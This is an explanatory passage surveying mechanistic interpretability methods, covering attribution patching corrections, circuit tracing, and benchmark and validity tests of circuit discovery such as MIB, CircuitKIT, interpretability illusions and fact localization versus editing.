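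The correction also saves time only if one calculation can serve many heads. By Zhang and Wang's count, five corrected steps take ten backward passes per head, while exact patching takes one forward pass per head. They propose computing Hδ for all the components together and reading off each one's share. In the a × b example, that would give a and b corrections of 0.5 each, although patching either one alone has no effect, because a joint calculation includes interactions between components, as EAP-IG does.

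Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate, to find components that need correcting. In one test on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. Because the score already includes the second-order term, applying the one-step correction takes no extra computation. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which components to patch exactly than for deciding which estimates to correct.

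### Learning from a few exact measurements

In a follow-up paper, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (October 2026) use exact patching of some neurons to correct the estimates for the rest. They first patch a small sample of neurons chosen to cover the whole range of estimated effects, then add the sample's median error to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. They use their remaining patching runs on the neurons with the largest estimates and replace those estimates with the exact effects.

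If the sampled errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5, the median is 0.2 and the mean is 1.16. Using the mean would let one badly estimated neuron distort all the others.

With 256 exact measurements per layer, the method's average error on Gemma-2-9B was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time was used only for patching the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, where 256 neurons are 1% of a layer, the error was 14% to 18% lower. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings.

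The correction adds little for someone who only wants to know which neurons matter most, since both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects on Gemma-2-9B. On the name task, the new method brought the error below 1% in 2.1 seconds per layer, compared with 16.4 seconds for patching the largest estimates. On subject–verb agreement, patching the 32 largest estimates was enough and took 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.25 seconds for the new method.

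Corrections from earlier prompts can also be reused on later ones if each component's error tends to recur. Reusing them cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% for attention heads on factual prompts, but raised it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. The exact measurements on the name task came mostly from prompts where the head had a large estimated effect, and the errors on those prompts were probably not typical.

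### Circuit tracing

Anthropic's circuit tracing replaces part of the network with something simpler, then traces effects through the replacement. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method on an 18-layer language model (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

One approach replaces the model's MLPs with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs.

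For each prompt, the method also freezes the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The interactions between features are then linear, as rakaar explains in *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the method. If a feature receives a total input of 5, the graph might divide this into 3 from one earlier feature, 1.5 from another and 0.5 from a word in the prompt, with no interactions left over.

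The transcoder's predictions aren't perfect, so the method adds error nodes for the difference. If an MLP's real output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 8, the error node supplies the other 2. The simplified model then gives the same output as the original on that prompt, but the graph doesn't show how the original model computed that 2.

The result is an attribution graph. According to the documentation for *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, the graph's nodes are the active features, the error nodes, the input tokens and the output logits. Each edge is the direct effect of one node on another. Because the frozen model is linear, gradients give these effects exactly, and the max(0, x − 1) problem doesn't arise. The approximation now comes from the transcoder and the freezing, so an edge that is exact for the frozen model may still be inaccurate for the original network.

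A companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's publicly released model. In one example from Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" by writing a second line that ended in "rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" were already active before the model began the second line, which suggests that it had chosen the rhyme in advance.

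They tested this by intervening on the features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added "green" instead, it wrote a line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. The second result is especially convincing because merely damaging the model would be unlikely to produce a sensible line ending in the chosen word. These interventions show that the features influence the ending, but not that the graph includes everything else that does, since other routes may run through the error nodes.

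Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing* reports that the method gave satisfying insight for only about 25% of the prompts the researchers tried. The researchers judged for themselves which graphs were useful, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy. The published examples therefore come from the minority of cases where the method worked well.

Freezing the attention patterns also leaves out why a head attends where it does. On the name task, an attribution graph could show the name movers copying "Anna" to the output, but not how the S-inhibition heads made them attend to that name. Knowledge Atlas adds that graphs are harder to read when a feature prevents an output.

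### How large the models have been

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers used patching to study how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. The faster methods generally haven't been applied to larger models, at least among models whose size is public.

| Method | Largest model tested | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | Qwen2-7B | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues |
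| Second-order correction | Gemma-2-9B | Zhang and Wang |
| Correction from exact measurements | Qwen3-32B | Zhang and colleagues |
| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed | Anthropic |

The final number in a model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made attribution graphs available for several popular open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

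Running a method on a large model is easier than checking its results there. For the models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, researchers could compare the estimates for whole heads or layers with the results of exact patching. Zhang and colleagues made the same comparison for neurons in three MLP layers of Qwen3-32B. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the main evidence comes from interventions on features that the researchers chose after studying the attribution graphs.

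## Testing the methods against known answers and repeated runs

Nobody knows the full mechanism of a large language model, so researchers can't check a method's claims about which parts deserve credit against a known answer. They can instead test the method on a system that people already understand, or repeat an analysis with different examples and settings to see whether the results change.

### Disabling transistors in a microprocessor

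Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip from an early Atari games console. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it completely. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

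Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 affected one or two games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about chips might conclude that there is a "Donkey Kong transistor".

No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. Each belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that any program might use. The game won't start without that transistor, but we can't infer what a component does from the task that fails without it. The simulation also covered only the start of each game, so some of the 1,565 transistors whose removal seemed harmless may matter later.

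Jonas and Kording suggest that lesioning the chip would reveal more if researchers could make it repeat a single mathematical operation. Narrow tasks such as GPT-2's name task are closer to this than a whole game is.

Recording the chip's activity without disabling any part of it was also misleading. The activity of five transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although none of them directly helped set it. Jonas and Kording also tried Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another's future. It correctly found that the chip's registers affect its accumulator, another small store of data, but for the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

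### Information flow in evolved networks

Ali Tehrani-Saleh and Christoph Adami ran a similar check in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2020). They evolved small networks of logic gates to detect motion or locate a sound, and used each network's wiring and logic to determine which neurons influenced which. They then compared these influences with estimates from transfer entropy, which measures how much one neuron's past improves predictions of another's next state, beyond what the second neuron's own past provides.

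Suppose a neuron fires only when exactly one of its two inputs has just fired, and each input fires at random half the time. Knowing either input alone still leaves a 50% chance that the neuron will fire, so the transfer entropy from each input is zero, even though flipping either one always changes whether the neuron fires.

In the evolved networks, transfer entropy missed some real influences and reported others that didn't exist. The extent of these errors depended strongly on the task. A low value therefore doesn't rule out a component's influence, and a high value is only a reason to test for that influence by intervening.

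### Networks with a built-in mechanism

Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, translates a program written in a small language directly into a transformer's weights, so the transformer's mechanism is known. If the program counts brackets, the programmer knows which head does the counting and can check whether a discovery method finds it. But these networks have unusually tidy weights, so a method that works on them may fail on a trained network.

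For InterpBench (2024), Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues trained each network to follow a chosen algorithm. During training, they swapped activations between runs, as in tests of causal abstraction, and rewarded the network for giving the answer the algorithm would give after the same change. They also swapped activations outside the chosen circuit and penalised any change in the output.

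The resulting weights are more realistic, and the circuit is still known. But the second part of the training discourages backups outside the circuit, and GPT-2 has several for the name task. So a method could do well on InterpBench and still miss redundant parts of an ordinary model.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a common benchmark with two tracks, four tasks and five models. The tasks are the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions.

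The first track compares methods for finding circuits. Each method produces circuits of several sizes, and its score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. A method that reaches a faithfulness of 0.8 with 1% of the connections therefore beats one that needs 20%. Methods based on attribution patching and on learned masks did best. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of EAP-IG has the highest average score.

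That average doesn't guarantee good results on a new task. When Makou and colleagues studied how models copy a sequence, circuits from EAP-IG gave the right answer only 2% to 15% of the time in the four larger models, while ACDC circuits of the same size did so 88% to 96% of the time. Makou and colleagues point out that EAP-IG ranks connections separately, so the top ones may not join up into a working circuit.

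The second track tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of a name. Each method gives a location and a way of describing the activations there. The test changes the variable in that description and checks whether the model's output changes as it should. Distributed alignment search, which is trained to find directions that pass this kind of test, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than individual neurons.

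*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition using the benchmark, methods that described activations with non-linear functions did substantially better. Their greater flexibility may help find variables that a model stores in a complicated way. As with learned masks, though, researchers should check that the method does much worse on an untrained network.

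The circuit track has no list of correct components for ordinary language models. A high score on these models shows that a method finds small, faithful circuits. The score's usefulness therefore depends on how well faithfulness measures what researchers want to know.

### How the replacement changes the score

In 2024, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed that faithfulness scores depend on details of the ablation, and that changing those details can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Two research teams may therefore report different scores for the same circuit simply because they replaced the ablated parts with different values.

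Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, respond to this problem with CircuitKIT, a software library that reports six checks instead of one:

- Patching: does the circuit still work when everything outside it has activations from the corrupted prompt?
- Ablation: does it still work when everything outside it outputs zero or an average?
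- Stability: does a new sample of examples give the same circuit?
- Robustness: does the circuit still work on altered prompts, such as paraphrases?
- Baselines: does it beat random circuits of the same size?
- Generalisation: does it work on a related task?

One study compared six discovery methods on GPT-2's name task, using a list of 15 heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. It computed the ablation score by setting the output of everything outside the circuit to zero.

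| Method | Patching score | Ablation score | Listed heads among its top 15 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP, which averages gradients along a path that adapts to the model | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| CD-T, which splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |
| IBCircuit, which learns a mask | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
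| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |

EAP-GP ties for first on patching but comes fifth on ablation, while CD-T goes from fourth to first. ACDC scores low partly because the comparison forces its set of connections into a fixed number of components.

CD-T found none of the listed heads, but that doesn't show that its circuit is wrong. Twelve of its top 15 components are MLPs, and the list can't be used to check those. It contains only heads because Wang and colleagues left every MLP running.

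The perfect patching scores are also less impressive than they look, because a circuit can include most of the model. With the same size setting, a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B kept 371 of the model's 528 heads and MLPs, or 70%. Comparing the circuits with random ones is more informative. The EAP-IG circuit scored 2.1 times as high as a random one on GPT-2, but only 1.2 times as high on Gemma-2-2B.

The two kinds of replacement gave the most different results on a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the patching test, the circuit recovered 85% of the normal difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. In the other test, which set the output of everything outside the circuit to zero, the model leaned further towards complying with harmful requests than it normally does with harmless ones. The circuit produces refusals only when the rest of the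 model is still active, so an investigator who ran only the patching test might wrongly conclude that the circuit is enough on its own.

Reporting several checks is worthwhile because it makes such disagreements visible, but which result to trust depends on the question. For example, the ablation score matters more to someone who plans to delete the rest of the model.

### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

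A circuit that passes tests of necessity may still not be specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested circuits for specificity on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They also tested for consistency, or whether mostly the same parts matter across examples of a task.

Researchers used EAP-IG to find the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples per task. They defined a task's circuit as the components that were in the top 10% for at least half of its examples. They then removed each circuit by setting its activations to zero and measured the effect on all six tasks.

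| Measure | Heads and whole MLPs | Individual MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's top components that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs were consistent but not specific. Removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing its own, because the circuits overlap so much. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs. These shared components resemble the 1,560 transistors that every game needed.

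Circuits made of neurons showed the reverse pattern. Few neurons recurred from example to example, so a task's circuit typically contained less than 1% of the model's neurons. But removing them usually hurt that task far more than the others, although removing the name task's neurons left accuracy unchanged.

Relevance patching gave the same overall pattern as EAP-IG but found different circuits. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number in at least one of them. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed these circuits more than changing the task did.

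These results show that a circuit isn't necessarily the model's addition circuit just because removing it stops the model adding. They are still consistent with the model needing those components to add. Sharing components across tasks isn't necessarily a fault in the method either, because the model may really use the same general-purpose parts for many tasks.

They also weaken the argument that a model solves two tasks in a similar way if their circuits share components, because tasks can also share components that every task needs. In GPT-2 Medium, earlier researchers found that the circuits for the name task and a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their heads, and took this as evidence that the model solves both in a similar way. Removing the shared heads and testing the model on an unrelated task would help tell these explanations apart.

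### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Makou and colleagues tested the opposite inference, that two different circuits must work in different ways. In their task, a model receives a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated tokens, then "A B C", and has to predict "D". They kept this copying rule the same throughout but drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands.

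One study ran ACDC three times for each of five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest of the five, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37. Repeated runs on new examples from the same band had an average overlap of 0.39, so a difference between one circuit for rare words and one for common words is weak evidence that the model copies them differently.

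The circuits also worked on each other's inputs. In Pythia-1.4B, they were right 88% of the time on their own condition and 86% on the others. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, but circuits from the more common words scored only 72% on the rarer bands. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rarer bands having larger circuits. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the rarer bands' circuits weren't consistently larger, and the difference reversed in four of the five models.

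They also report that the connections specific to one band help almost as much on the other bands as on their own. In Pythia-1.4B, adding them to the connections common to all conditions raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and by 73.3 on the others. But 75.6 points is the entire gap between the common connections and a full circuit, so the added connections seem to include many that several bands share. If so, the result is less surprising, but it still shows that the circuits transfer well.

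A test that never detects separate mechanisms would give the same result, so the researchers built a case with two mechanisms. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall an answer from a memorised table, with the prompt's first token determining which rule applied. In six of the networks, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. The overlap was 0.21 between circuits for different rules, compared with 0.79 between repeated runs on the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small networks designed to have them.

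Another of their tests is weaker than it looks. They swapped activations between prompts from different frequency bands, and the model then gave the other prompt's answer almost every time, whichever bands were involved. But in three of the five models, they report this result for the last layer. The model has already computed its answer by that layer, so the swap would transfer the answer however the model had computed it.

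A common way of scoring circuits can hide these differences by making an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the discovery method rejected. Scoring the connections common to all conditions this way raised accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

One run of a discovery method doesn't identify a unique circuit, and a difference between two circuits isn't enough to show a difference in mechanism. Connections that reappear across runs are a safer basis for credit. Makou and colleagues recommend doing at least three runs and keeping only the connections that most runs select. This resembles rerunning a prompt in EvoReplay to see which results recur.

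### Several explanations for one network

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. They listed every possible explanation of the networks and counted those that met the field's usual criteria. According to Makou and colleagues, a network could have several circuits that made no errors, each circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass causal tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

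For example, suppose a network must output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Its first hidden unit is on if either input is 1, and its second is on only if both are. The final step could be described as "first unit on and second unit off" or "exactly one unit on". Both descriptions are right for all four possible inputs.

The two descriptions disagree only when the second unit is on and the first is off, which no input produces. An investigator can force the units into that state and see what the network does, but the result describes behaviour that never occurs in normal use. Someone who cares only about normal use therefore has no reason to prefer one description over the other.

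So passing every test doesn't prove that an explanation is the only correct one. Failing a test can still rule an explanation out, and claims shared by all the explanations that pass are better supported. In this example, both descriptions agree on what the two hidden units detect.

### Patching an unused pathway

Variables are often spread across many neurons, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction in the space of activations, called a subspace. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that such a patch can produce the expected output without changing the pathway the model normally uses.

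Suppose a network receives a number x and has three neurons with activations (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second neuron's activation plus the third's, so it normally outputs x. That output comes entirely from the third neuron. The first also carries x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

Running the network on 1 gives the activations (1, 0, 1), and running it on 5 gives (5, 0, 5). To patch the direction (1, 1, 0) from the second run into the first, an investigator finds how far apart the two runs are along that direction and moves the first run's activations by that amount. The difference between the runs is (4, 0, 4), and the part along (1, 1, 0) is (2, 2, 0). The patched activations are therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

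That is exactly what a successful patch of x should produce, but the third neuron hasn't changed. The patch used the first neuron's information about x to switch on the second neuron, which is never active in normal use. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and found examples in language models, including on the name task.

One check is to remove the part of the patched direction that can't affect the output. Here, that leaves only the second neuron, whose activation is 0 in both runs, so the patch has no effect. Patching the third neuron alone still gives 5.

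Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They also argued that the illusions found in real models were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The reply is a good reason not to reject every subspace that fails the check, since a model may spread a variable across directions in ways that the check flags. But the arithmetic of the example still holds. The expected change in output shows that a subspace can control the model's behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it. Distributed alignment search looks for directions that produce the expected output, so its success in the benchmark is limited evidence for the same reason.

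### Finding a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues tested the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where patching shows the model stores it. They used causal tracing, a form of patching that adds noise to the prompt and then restores activations to see which ones bring back the right answer. They compared these results with how well they could overwrite the fact by editing the MLP in each layer.

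The tracing results didn't help in choosing which layer to edit. The researchers could change facts by editing layers where, according to tracing, the model didn't store them. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact. For one kind, the tracing results were related to success, but the layer they edited was a far better predictor.

This makes sense if many parts of the model can affect the answer. In the three-part program, A and B find answers and C only prints them, but a programmer could still make the program print "Rome" by changing C. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where a fact came from, just as locating a fact doesn't show where to edit it. Tracing still measures which activations are enough to restore an answer.

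Seth and colleagues found similar gaps between explaining a behaviour and changing a model. They removed 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using different methods to select the parts least important for answering a set of yes-or-no questions. The model kept 98.6% of its original accuracy with IBCircuit, 57.1% with EAP-IG and 51.9% with random selection. Across ten selection methods, those with better patching scores tended to leave the model less accurate after pruning (rank correlation −0.78). They caution that this comes from a single run on one model and task, and that the direction of the relationship changes between tasks.

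In experiments that trained only 30% of a model's parameters, using a circuit to choose them was no better than choosing at random. Across 16 combinations of model and selection method, the average difference in accuracy was −0.1 points. Training only part of the model preserved its general language ability better than training all of it, but a random 30% preserved it about as well as a 30% chosen using a circuit.
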